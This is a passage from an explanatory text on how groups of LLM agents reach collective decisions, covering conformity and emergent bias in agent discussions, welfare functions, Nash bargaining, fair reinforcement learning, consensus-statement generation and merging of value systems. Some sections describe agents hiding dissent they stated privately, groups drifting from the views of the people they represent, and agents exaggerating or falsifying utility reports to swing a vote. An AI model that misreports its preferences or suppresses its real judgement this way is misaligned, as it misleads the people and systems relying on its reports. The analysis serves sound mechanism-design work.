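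Both patterns appeared in groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B. When the options were "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 90 percent of agents started with biological sex classification, almost every group stayed there. Groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" ended up with renewable energy whatever the initial split. The paper calls a group misaligned if it settles on the position its model leans against, regardless of which position is better. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the fitted formula implied that groups could remain misaligned on about 60 percent of pairs with Gemini and 30 percent with ChatGPT.

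A temporary majority can have a permanent effect. When 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined the 50 Gemma agents discussing gender, the group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. In the discussion of energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

A bias can spread even when agents don't see the whole group. In Flint, Aiello and colleagues' *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two words. They gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and each agent remembered its last five meetings. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory.

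With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", individual agents had no initial preference. Yet groups settled on "African" more often as they grew:

| Agents | Groups that settled on "African" (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 |
| 10 | 72.0 |
| 100 | 98.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

In a small group, a few early matches can decide the outcome by chance. In a large group these accidents average out, so a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome every time. A group can also choose the opposite of what its members prefer individually. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so testing one agent is a poor way to predict what a group will do.

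### Bias in debates and discussions

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) applies a similar formula to multi-agent debate. The pull toward agreement has strength λz/T, where λ is the model's conformity, z is the number of other agents each agent hears from, and T is the sampling temperature. When this exceeds about 1, a slight bias in each agent can grow into a bias shared by nearly all of them. The change would be abrupt in a very large group, a phase transition like water freezing, but it is more gradual in debates among a few agents.

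Okawa had ten agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano choose share portfolios over seven rounds. At low temperatures, they settled within one or two rounds on portfolios weighted towards American companies, and returns were lower. In another test, six GPT-3.5 agents compared chatbot replies and came to favour those that GPT-3.5 had written. Higher temperatures weakened both biases.

However, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that varying the temperature between 0.2 and 1 had no substantial effect on how strongly agents followed the majority. They also measured a weaker majority force in larger groups, whereas Okawa's formula implies a stronger pull when each agent hears from more peers. The studies used different tasks and prompts, so a designer can't assume that a higher temperature or a smaller group will reduce conformity in a new system.

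Discussion affects answers to questions of fact and questions of opinion differently. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated about 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. The agents ran on four small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. On mathematics problems, majorities switched from wrong to right answers more often than from right to wrong. A model fitted to the results suggests that agents with the right answer had more influence on the others. The martingale argument about debate rules out this kind of unequal influence.

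Political statements, such as one about mandatory vaccination, have no correct answer for the agents to converge on, and discussion often moved the groups to the right. The agents had profiles adapted from real people's demographics, politics and personalities. If such agents were deciding on behalf of those people, the drift would replace some of those people's views with the language model's bias.

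Even on questions of fact, agreement can grow much faster than accuracy. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debating groups stopped changing their answers after a single turn more often than agents that reconsidered alone. The gap was 10 to 56 percentage points, depending on the model. With Qwen, debate raised accuracy only from 88.0 to 89.2 percent.

Newer models vary widely in how far they converge. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) compared groups that discussed an issue with agents that reconsidered it alone. Discussion reduced the spread of opinions from 0.58 to 0.39 with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.41 to 0.18 with Claude Opus 5. Only 60 percent of the Claude agents stayed on the side the experimenters had assigned them when they discussed the issue, compared with all of them when they didn't. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents held their positions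 with or without discussion.

### Keeping coordination without hiding dissent

Whether the majority force is useful depends on the decision. It helps when the delivery agents pick a radio channel, because it lets them agree without a leader. When they judge whether the bridge is open, it helps only if the agents with good evidence have more influence than the rest. It does the most harm when they choose a loading schedule, because if agents copy one another before they vote, even a fair voting rule will count the copied preferences instead of the agents' own.

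One remedy is to mix models. Okawa compared groups of three agents running on the same model with groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. As Okawa varied the bias built into the agents, the average final opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. Mixing works because the models respond to the same majority with different strengths, so fewer agents switch at once. Giving agents slightly different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance in the portfolio and chatbot tests.

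If three agents in a mixed group come from one model family and share a mistake, a correct answer from a different family might strengthen their agreement, given how Soffer and colleagues' agents treated outsiders. Removing model names from messages would be a simple precaution, although agents might still recognise one another's style.

Soffer and colleagues also recommend collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others'. They didn't test this, but independent drafts raised accuracy in Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments on discussion. The method could also reveal dissent, since agents that stayed quiet in the group in YS's experiment had stated their opposition in private interviews beforehand. Telling agents the result of an anonymous poll often failed to get opponents to speak up, so it would be safer to count the private answers as binding votes than to read them out and let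 the discussion continue.

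## Choosing the outcome that treats members fairly

A secret and honest vote can still produce a lopsided result. At the dock, plurality voting picks schedule A, which leaves four of the seven agents with a utility of 1 or 2. The group can instead use a welfare function, which scores each schedule by all seven agents' utilities. Welfare functions differ in how much one agent's loss counts against another's gain.

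### The main welfare functions

Suppose an option gives the n members of a group utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. The utilitarian sum adds them, maximin takes the lowest, and the Nash product multiplies them. The generalized Gini welfare function sorts them from the lowest, u₍₁₎, to the highest, u₍ₙ₎, and takes a weighted sum that gives lower utilities more weight (w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ). In the table, its weights run from 7 for the lowest utility down to 1 for the highest.

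| Welfare function | Formula | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | 36 | 35 | 32 | A |
| Maximin | min(u₁, u₂, … uₙ) | 1 | 3 | 4 | C |
| Nash product | u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ | 4,000 | 55,125 | 36,864 | B |
| Generalized Gini | w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎ | 91 | 120 | 118 | B |

Leximin is a version of maximin that breaks ties. If the worst-off member is equally badly off under two options, it compares the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. There is no tie at the dock, so leximin also picks C. The philosopher John Rawls endorsed leximin, although he applied it to basic goods such as rights and income instead of welfare.

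The Gini weights can change the winner. C wins if each weight is half the one before, but A wins, as it does under the sum, if the weights are nearly equal, running from 1.06 down to 1. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) lists the sum, maximin and leximin as special cases of the generalized Gini function. Equal weights give the sum, putting all the weight on the lowest utility gives maximin, and making each weight vastly larger than the next gives leximin.

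Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe another family of welfare functions, the power means:

((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0 it approaches the nth root of the Nash product, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest utility. At the dock, A scores highest if p is above about 0.9, C if p is below about −1.5, and B in between. A group would therefore choose A only if it gave almost no extra weight to its worse-off members.

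### Efficiency, impartiality and transfers

Zimmer and colleagues define a fair welfare function by three properties:

- **Efficiency:** the score rises whenever some member gains and nobody loses.
- **Impartiality:** the score stays the same if members swap utilities.
- **Equity:** the score rises when utility moves from a better-off member to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle.

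All the functions above are impartial, but they respond differently to transfers. Suppose that, under schedule A, one unit of utility moved from an agent with 10 to an agent with 1. The sum would stay at 36, and the minimum would stay at 1 because another agent also has 1. The Nash product would rise from 4,000 to 7,200 and the Gini score from 91 to 94. Leximin would also count this as an improvement, because the second-lowest utility would rise from 1 to 2.

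| Welfare function | Rewards every gain | Rewards every transfer to a worse-off member |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | No |
| Maximin | No | No |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes, if all utilities are above zero | Yes, if all utilities are above zero |
| Generalized Gini | Yes | Yes |

Maximin fails the efficiency test because it depends only on how the worst-off agent does. It gives schedule C the same score as a schedule worth 4 to every agent, even though C gives two agents 6. The Nash product is zero whenever one agent gets nothing, however well the others do, so it can't distinguish between outcomes where that happens.

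In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) reject the sum because it can sacrifice some users to raise the total, and maximin because it often leads to inefficient results. They use the generalized Gini function, which has all three properties. But someone must still choose its weights, and in the dock example the weights determine which schedule is chosen.

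### Bargaining and the value of a fallback

The Nash product comes from a theory of bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how to share the gain. If they fail to agree, each gets a fallback known as the disagreement point. Nash measured each person's utility as the gain over that fallback, allowed lotteries between deals, and set four requirements (axioms) for a solution:

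- No other deal would make both people better off.
- If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the deal.
- If some of the rejected deals become unavailable, the chosen deal stays the same.

Economists call the last requirement independence of irrelevant alternatives, although it differs from Arrow's condition of that name.

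Nash proved that only one solution meets all four requirements, namely the deal with the highest product of gains. We can rescale the utilities so that this deal is worth 1 to each person. No other deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the original would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the highest product. The real deals therefore all belong to a larger, symmetrical set of deals whose gains add up to at most 2. In that larger set, the first two requirements pick the deal worth 1 to each person. Since this deal is also one of the real deals, the last requirement makes it the solution for them too.

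In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small items. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall to 56.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's independence condition with one about what happens when one person's opportunities improve. This leads to a different solution, which gives both people the same fraction of the most each could get. Suppose two vans share 100 minutes at a dock, but the second can use at most 50. Nash's solution gives each van 50 minutes. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each van two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 minutes for the first and 33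 for the second.

A member with a better fallback gets a better deal. If two vans can each use all 100 minutes and neither has an alternative, they get 50 minutes each. If the first van could get 40 minutes at another dock, the product of gains is (x − 40)(100 − x), where x is the first van's share. This is highest at x = 70, so the first van gets 20 extra minutes without using the other dock. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks language agents by how well they negotiate, uses the standard term for such a fallback, "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA.

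The Nash products in the table for the loading schedules assume that every agent's fallback is worth zero. If the three agents that favour A could instead use another dock worth 4 to each of them, each would gain 6 under A, 1 under B and 0 under C, and the products would be 864, 441 and 0. A would then win instead of B, and the four agents that rank A last would get their worst outcome because of an alternative that nobody used.

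Whether this is fair depends on the purpose of the decision. Agents that can walk away won't accept less than their fallback, so a stable agreement has to give them at least that much. But if some owners can afford better alternatives for their agents, Nash's solution will favor those agents in every deal. A designer who wants to prevent this could give every agent the same fallback, such as yesterday's schedule.

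LLM agents that bargain on their own rarely reach a deal that is both efficient and even. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested LLM agents as buyers and sellers on 160 tasks. Agents running on a Claude model came close to the largest possible joint benefit 21.2 percent of the time, and agents running on GPT-5.4 did so 14.5 percent of the time. With either model, only about 8 percent of outcomes both came close to that maximum and were reasonably even, by a standard that allows a split of about 72 to 28. It may therefore be better for ordinary code to compute the outcome after the agents state their utilities.

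### Can utilities be compared?

Adding up the delivery agents' utilities makes sense only if a gain of 1 matters as much for one agent as for another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sum requires comparing agents' gains and losses, while maximin and leximin require comparing their utility levels, meaning who is better off than whom. The generalized Gini function requires both, since it sorts the utilities and then adds them. The Nash product requires neither, but each agent's utility must have a meaningful zero.

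The next table shows what happens at the dock if the two agents that favour C report the same preferences on a different scale.

| Reports of the two agents that favour C | Sum | Maximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | A | C | B |
| All multiplied by 10 | C | B | B |
| All raised by 5 | A | B | B |

Multiplying an agent's reports by 10 multiplies every schedule's Nash product by 10, so the ranking can't change. Adding 5 to the reports can change the ranking, and here it moves A ahead of C, although B still wins.

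One reply to the objection is to compare agents by things anyone can count, such as minutes of delay or completed deliveries, because nobody can check whether two agents feel equally satisfied. But these measures leave out how much a delay matters, and the same delay matters more for a van carrying frozen fish than for one carrying bricks.

Another approach is to rescale each agent's scores so that its best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. In the dock example, the totals become 3.0 for A, 3.3 for B and 2.8 for C, so B wins. This assumes that every agent has the same amount at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia also warns about members with expensive tastes, who can end up with more resources because they are hard to please, and about members who have learned to want little.

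A group can also choose a rule that needs less information. Under a head-count rule, the group agrees on a minimum acceptable utility and picks the option that leaves the fewest members below it. If the minimum is 4, A leaves four members below it, B leaves two and C leaves none. This rule is crude because it ignores how far below the minimum each member falls.

Without any such comparisons, even a shared zero, Arrow's theorem applies again. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, when both levels and gains are comparable, a rule that meets certain conditions must be either leximin or essentially the sum. One of those conditions is that the rule ignores members who are indifferent between all the options. The proof does not rule out the Nash product, which relies on a fixed zero, or the generalized Gini function, which lets indifferent members affect the result. *Interpersonal Comparisons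 of What?* (2023) concludes that collective choice does not strictly require welfare comparisons, but that a broader version of this requirement is defensible.

### Exaggerated reports

Even when utilities are comparable, agents may not report them honestly. Under the utilitarian sum, as under score voting, an agent that ranks B first can make B win by reporting 10 instead of its true utility of 7.

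Under maximin, agents can gain by claiming that an outcome is worse for them than it is. C wins if everyone is honest. But if one agent that favours A claims that C is worth 1 to it instead of 4, C's minimum falls below B's. B then wins, and the agent gets 5 instead of 4.

The Nash product is vulnerable to the same trick. If one agent that favours C reports 1 instead of 3 for B, the product for B falls to 18,375 and C wins. Reports of zero are worse, because they act as vetoes. A single agent that favours A could make A win by reporting zero for both B and C.

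Setting each agent's best option to 1 and its worst to 0 prevents agents from inflating their whole scale, but they can still lie about the options in between. If all three agents that favour A claimed that B was no better for them than C, A would win by 3.0 to 2.8. Calculating utilities from records that agents can't edit, such as delivery logs, is safer, although these records may not cover everything an agent's owner cares about.

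### Fair on average or fair every time

Lotteries raise another difficulty. Fan and colleagues give an example with two users and two policies (rules for choosing actions). One policy flips a coin and gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser nothing. The other always gives each user slightly less than 0.5, say 0.49.

| Policy | Expected rewards | Nash welfare of the expected rewards | Expected Nash welfare |
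|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sure split | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Nash welfare here is the square root of the product of the two rewards. The coin flip does better if the group averages the rewards before measuring welfare, but much worse if it measures the welfare of each result and then averages, because every flip leaves someone with nothing. The order makes no difference when welfare is the sum of the rewards. For Nash welfare and other functions that favour equality, the average welfare of the results never exceeds the welfare of the average rewards. The same policy can therefore be best under one order of calculation and worst under the other.

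The dock example has the same gap. If the delivery agents allow lotteries and maximise the product of their expected utilities, the best lottery gives A a probability of 10 percent, B 61 percent and C 29 percent. The product is then about 60,400, compared with 55,125 for choosing B outright. But the lottery can still select A, which leaves four agents with a utility of 1 or 2.

Researchers disagree about whether to judge fairness by each result or by expected rewards. Fan and colleagues want each result to be fair, so that a policy that is unfair every time it runs can't count as fair. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that only welfare computed from expected rewards properly guarantees fair treatment across users. Nash accepted that a fair bargain might be a lottery that only one side wins.

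The better standard probably depends on how often the group repeats the decision. If the dock draws a schedule every morning, luck will mostly even out over a year, so fairness in expectation may be enough. When a group decides something only once, such as who gets the only permanent parking space, the losers have no later draws to even out their luck.

Memory can bring the two standards closer together. If two agents flip a coin each day for the best slot, there is a 50% chance that the same agent gets it on both of the first two days. If they take turns, each gets it once. Taking turns requires a policy that keeps track of who got the slot the day before. Siddique, Li and colleagues built a system that keeps a running total of what each user has received. It leaves a trained policy unchanged and adjusts the probability of each action to favour fairer totals.

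A policy that guarantees fair results is also harder to compute. Fan and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare. The proof treats each decision as giving one indivisible item to one user, and finding the fairest way to distribute such items is already a hard problem. An efficient method does exist, however, for the Nash welfare of expected rewards.

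### Learning to be fair

For a one-off choice among three schedules, ordinary code can compute all of these scores. Tasks such as controlling traffic have too many possible sequences of actions to list, so researchers use reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards.

Zimmer and colleagues gave each agent two neural networks. The self-oriented network learns to get good results for the agent's own users. The team-oriented network takes the first network's suggested action, together with reports of how well the neighbours' users are doing, and learns to raise the group's welfare score. Agents mostly use the self-oriented network early in training and gradually switch to the team-oriented one, because an agent has to learn how to produce a benefit before it can learn to share it.

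In one test, nine agents controlled the traffic lights at nine intersections, some busier than others. Agents trained with the generalized Gini function had the shortest waiting times of all the methods tested. They did better than agents that each looked after their own intersection, which suggests that fairness and efficiency don't always conflict. But evenness alone is a poor goal. In a simulated data centre, giving each computer a fixed bandwidth produced the most even results, but less total bandwidth than most of the learned policies.

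*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) studies selfish agents that take turns leading. A mediator, which is a separate learning program, decides only who leads next, with the aim of raising the worst-off agent's reward. In a simple case, two players want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. The leader picks the outing and gets a reward of 2, while the follower gets 1. Alternating the lead maximises the lower of the two players' total rewards.

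Taking turns as leader is not enough if leaders can choose between a selfish action and a fair one. In a version of the game of chicken, a leader that drives straight gets a payoff of 7 and the follower gets 2. If the leader brakes, both get 6. Over four rounds, two selfish agents that take turns leading get 18 each, but they would get 24 each if every leader braked.

The mediator takes past rewards into account when it chooses the next leader, which encourages leaders to brake. This incentive disappears in the last round because leaders have no future turn to lose. The mediator therefore also threatens to move rewards between the agents at the end of the game.

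With both incentives, groups of two and four agents reached the fairest possible result in the game of chicken and came close to it in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Letting the agents vote for a leader gave erratic results, because selfish agents often failed to agree on one. The mediator's success depends on the agents wanting to lead, and Dodwadmath and Maghsudi did not study games in which followers do better than leaders. Followers also had to respond in a predictable, short-sighted way, and everyone had to trust the mediator.

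### Writing a statement that everyone can accept

Sometimes a group needs a written position instead of a schedule. The earlier Habermas Machine generates several statements from people's opinions and has the group vote on them. Even if the vote is fair, the language model determines which statements the group can vote on. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) instead build fairness into the choice of each token, or word fragment.

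They represent each member by a language model prompted with that member's opinion. The member's utility for a statement is the probability that this model would write it, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In their example, one member wants solar power and the other wants nuclear power. The table shows the members' utilities, as percentages, for four possible endings to "We should".

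| Ending | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 56 | 63 | 56 |
| go nuclear | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| invest in clean energy prioritizing solar | 49 | 14 | 14 |
| wait and see | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first ending wins under maximin. It is also better for both members than any of the others, so every efficient rule would pick it. Blair and Larson's main algorithm is for cases without such an easy compromise:

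1. A language model proposes a limited number of next tokens at each point, which produces a tree of possible statements.
2. The algorithm calculates every member's utility for each complete statement.
3. It finds the lottery over statements that maximises the product of the members' expected utilities.
4. It writes a statement one token at a time. The chance of each token is the total probability of the statements that continue with it, divided by the total probability of all the statements that are still possible.

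The last step reproduces the lottery exactly, and the lottery is in the ex-ante core, which means that no coalition could do better by taking its share of the probability and leaving. A coalition of s of the n members has a share of s/n. It would leave if it could use that share to make at least one of its members better off and none worse off, even if the remaining probability gave them nothing.

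In the loading schedule example, the two agents that favour C get a utility of 1 if the group always chooses A. Their share of 2/7 would let them have C with that probability, for an average utility of 2/7 × 6, or about 1.7, so they would leave. The lottery that maximises the Nash product gives them an average of 3.7, so they would stay.

No coalition can gain by leaving a lottery that maximizes the Nash product. For any alternative lottery, the ratios of each member's new expected utility to its old one add up to at most n. A coalition of s members would leave only if each member's ratio was at least n/s and at least one was higher, but then the coalition's ratios alone would add up to more than n.

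Blair and Larson tested the guarantee on small artificial trees, and it held at every level of disagreement. But when opinions were polarised, always choosing the statement with the highest sum gave coalitions strong reasons to leave.

The main obstacle is the size of the tree. Even with only two options per token, there are about a quadrillion possible 50-token statements. Choosing whole blocks of tokens makes the tree smaller, but the guarantee then covers only the statements that remain. If the smaller tree leaves out a statement that everyone likes, the result can be far worse than the best statement in the full tree.

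A lottery is also of little use to a group that needs a single statement. For this case, Blair and Larson look for the statement with the highest utility for the least satisfied member. Their best method, beam search, keeps only the four most promising partial statements at each step and extends them. Another method, finite lookahead, evaluates possible sequences of the next four tokens before choosing each token.

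They tested both methods on three issues with Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity measures how unlikely a statement is according to a model, so lower is better. The table shows it for the member whose model gives the statement the lowest probability.

| Method | Perplexity for the least satisfied member |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine's procedure, run by prompting | 9.67 |
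| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

This measure gives the new methods an advantage, because both search directly for statements that score well on it. The original Habermas Machine also used a different model, and Llama may have assigned its statements low probabilities because of their style, regardless of their content. The comparison with four complete drafts is fairer, since the same model wrote them and the same measure picked the best.

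A low perplexity doesn't necessarily mean a person would agree with the statement. Blair and Larson compared the model's scores with ratings from 42 people who had written about abortion. The scores matched the ratings better when the model was given more of each person's opinion, but the match was still fairly weak with the full text. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) likewise argues that language models are poor at predicting people's views of new statements, especially on contested topics.

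The method might work better for LLM agents, because a group could use each agent's own model and instructions instead of an imitation of a person. It would still favour statements the agent is likely to write, which may not be the ones that serve its owner best. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions, until researchers understand the method better.

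## Ethical standards expressed as weighted values

Welfare functions take each agent's utilities as given, but an agent may work out its utilities from standards such as safety and punctuality. If a group agrees on those standards, it can apply them to many decisions instead of bargaining over each one.

### Scores and weights

A value system has four parts: a set of values, a set of options, a matrix that scores each option under each value, and weights that show how much each value matters and add up to 1. This is the definition that Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, use. The simplest way to get a utility from a value system is to multiply each score by the weight of its value and add up the results. One of the two delivery agents that rank the schedules B, C, A might have this value system:

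| Value | Weight | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.6 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Punctuality | 0.4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Utility | | 2 | 7 | 4 |

B's utility, for example, is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7. The same method can help a group choose rules. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) weighs the moral values a rule supports alongside its cost.

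Agents can disagree about the weights, the scores or both. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues give an example in which four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, based on power, tradition and safety. These are their weights for safety and their safety scores, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best):

| Friend | Weight of safety | Private car | Car sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
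| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 7 |

Friend 2 thinks sharing is safer because he doesn't consider himself a good driver. Friends 1 and 4 would disagree about which option is safer even if they gave safety the same weight. They also give opposite scores for power and tradition, so no change in their weights would lead them to the same choice.

Averaging doesn't resolve this kind of disagreement. The average of friend 1's and friend 4's scores is 4 for both options under every value, which gives no reason to choose one over the other. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) describe a similar problem in *Finding our common moral values*, where two people both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. A merged value system would still put security first, but its account of what security requires might suit neither of them. They suggest leaving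 out values whose scores are too far apart, or splitting "security" into "public security" and "private security".

### Merging value systems by distance

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the group value system that is closest to the members' own. For a single number, such as the weight of safety, their method picks the s that minimises

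(c₁|x₁ − s|ᵖ + c₂|x₂ − s|ᵖ + … + cₙ|xₙ − s|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is member i's number and cᵢ is that member's influence. The expression is called an ℓp distance, and p can be any number from 1 to infinity. The method first merges the scores this way, adding up the differences over the whole matrix, then merges the members' preferences between values.

Suppose five agents with equal influence give safety weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. With p = 1, the best group weight is the median, 0.2. With p = 2, it is the mean, 0.3. As p rises further, the largest difference counts for more. At p = ∞ only the largest difference counts, so the best group weight is 0.5, the midpoint between the lowest and highest weights.

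| p | Group weight | Total distance from members | Distance from the furthest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore treat p as a parameter that ranges from utilitarian to egalitarian. The lowest setting minimises the members' total distance from the group standard, much as the utilitarian sum maximises their total benefit. The highest setting minimises the distance of the furthest member, which resembles maximin.

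### Is p really an ethical dial?

The comparison with utilitarianism assumes that a member's loss is proportional to its distance from the group standard. If losses instead grow with the square of the distance, the mean has the smallest total loss, so p = 2 is the utilitarian setting. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) concludes that the intermediate settings of a different parameter, used in training prediction models, are also utilitarian, but with another measure of utility.

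The comparison with maximin is also loose. Maximin helps the member who is worst off, whereas p = ∞ helps the member with the most unusual opinion, who may be doing very well. Abia and colleagues recommend high settings of p for protecting minorities, such as people who need ramps instead of stairs. But a high setting gives the same help to a saboteur who reports an extreme weight. The filters that protect a group from false numbers discard the highest and lowest reports, which are the only ones p = ∞ uses.

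High settings also let agents gain by exaggerating. If one of the agents that gave safety a weight of 0.1 reported 0 instead, the midpoint would fall from 0.5 to 0.45 and the mean from 0.3 to 0.28, both closer to what that agent wants. The median would stay at 0.2. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021), a study of how groups combine judgments, likewise finds that egalitarian methods have difficulty preventing agents from gaining by misreporting their judgments.

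Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on two values, religiosity and permissiveness, using data for 34 countries from the European Values Study, a large survey. A country's preference for religiosity was the share of its people who called religion important, which ranged from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. The table combines their results with those of a later paper, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024). A figure above 0.5 means the group prefers religiosity.

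| p | Equal influence | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When influence depends on population, the group switches from permissiveness to religiosity between p = 2 and p = 3. At p = ∞, population makes no difference because the result is the midpoint between Czechia and Georgia, which together have only about 2 percent of the 687 million people covered.

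The result for p = 1 with equal influence is arbitrary. Seventeen of the countries are below 0.5 and seventeen are above it, and any value from 0.48 to 0.51 gives the same total distance. The software returned 0.504, which counts as a preference for religiosity, but 0.49 would have been equally good.

At p = ∞, the scores are not fully determined either. Both papers used the same survey data, but the score for divorce under permissiveness was 0.234 in the 2022 paper and 0.159 in the 2024 paper. The countries disagreed most about non-religious people's judgement of parenting by same-sex couples, for which both papers give a score of −0.077. The other scores can vary without increasing the largest disagreement. Breaking ties as leximin does could determine them.

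The 2024 paper also used a 2020 consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Residents divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. From these answers, researchers estimated how 795 people ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They also estimated which values each person considered relevant to each policy, scoring each value 1 if relevant and 0 if not.

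The scores were useless at both extremes of p. With p = 1, every score was 0, because no value was relevant to any policy for more than half the people. With p = ∞, every score was 0.5, the midpoint between 0 and 1, because people disagreed at least once about every value-policy pair. The five values also tied in the group's ranking. Only the mean was informative. For example, 45 percent of people connected leadership with a policy of putting the municipality in charge, and 40 percent connected self-determination with letting residents generate their own energy.

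Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ cut the largest gap between a person's scores and the group's from 1 to 0.5, but the average gap grew about sevenfold. In the ranking of values, the largest gap fell from 3 places to 2, while the average gap rose by only up to 8 percent.

The effect of a given p depends on the data. In the European study, results were practically the same as at p = ∞ once p exceeded 6 or 7, while in the Dutch study this took 13 to 15. The turning point between the utilitarian and egalitarian ends can also differ between scores and preferences. In the 2022 paper, with influence weighted by population, p = 2.5 was closer to the egalitarian end for the scores but to the utilitarian end for the preferences. Instead of choosing a single p, *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) looks for one consensus that balances several values of p, and reports that earlier attempts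 leaned heavily towards p = 1.

### Letting several agreements form

If four agents give safety a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 and one gives it 0.9, any single standard will be far from somebody. Two standards, 0.15 for the four agents and 0.9 for the fifth, would leave nobody more than 0.05 away. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues designed a method that lets such groups form without a central authority:

1. Each agent states its scores and weights, and sets one limit for each that shows how far it is willing to concede.
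2. Two agents form a link if the distance between their value systems is within both agents' limits.
3. In each round, every agent moves part of the way towards its neighbours' current scores and weights, as in repeated averaging. It also takes a small step back towards its own original position. It then adjusts the result so that the scores stay on the scale and the weights add up to 1.
4. Agents drop any link that now exceeds a limit and can form new links with agents that have come close enough.
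5. The steps back get smaller over time, so each connected group settles on one value system.

The step back is a gradient step, meaning that it goes in the direction that raises the agent's own utility fastest. An agent's utility falls with the square of the distance from its original position, and falls faster for values that the agent considers important. If x is the group's score for an option, xᵢ is agent i's own score and wᵢ is the weight agent i gives the value concerned, the loss is

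((x − xᵢ)/(1 − wᵢ))²

Friends 2 and 3 both gave the private car a safety score of 3, but friend 2 cares more about safety. If their group settled on 4, friend 2 would therefore lose more: (1/0.4)², or 6.25, compared with (1/0.7)², or about 2, for friend 3. If all four friends ended up in one group, the car's safety score would be about 3.1 instead of the plain mean, 3.5.

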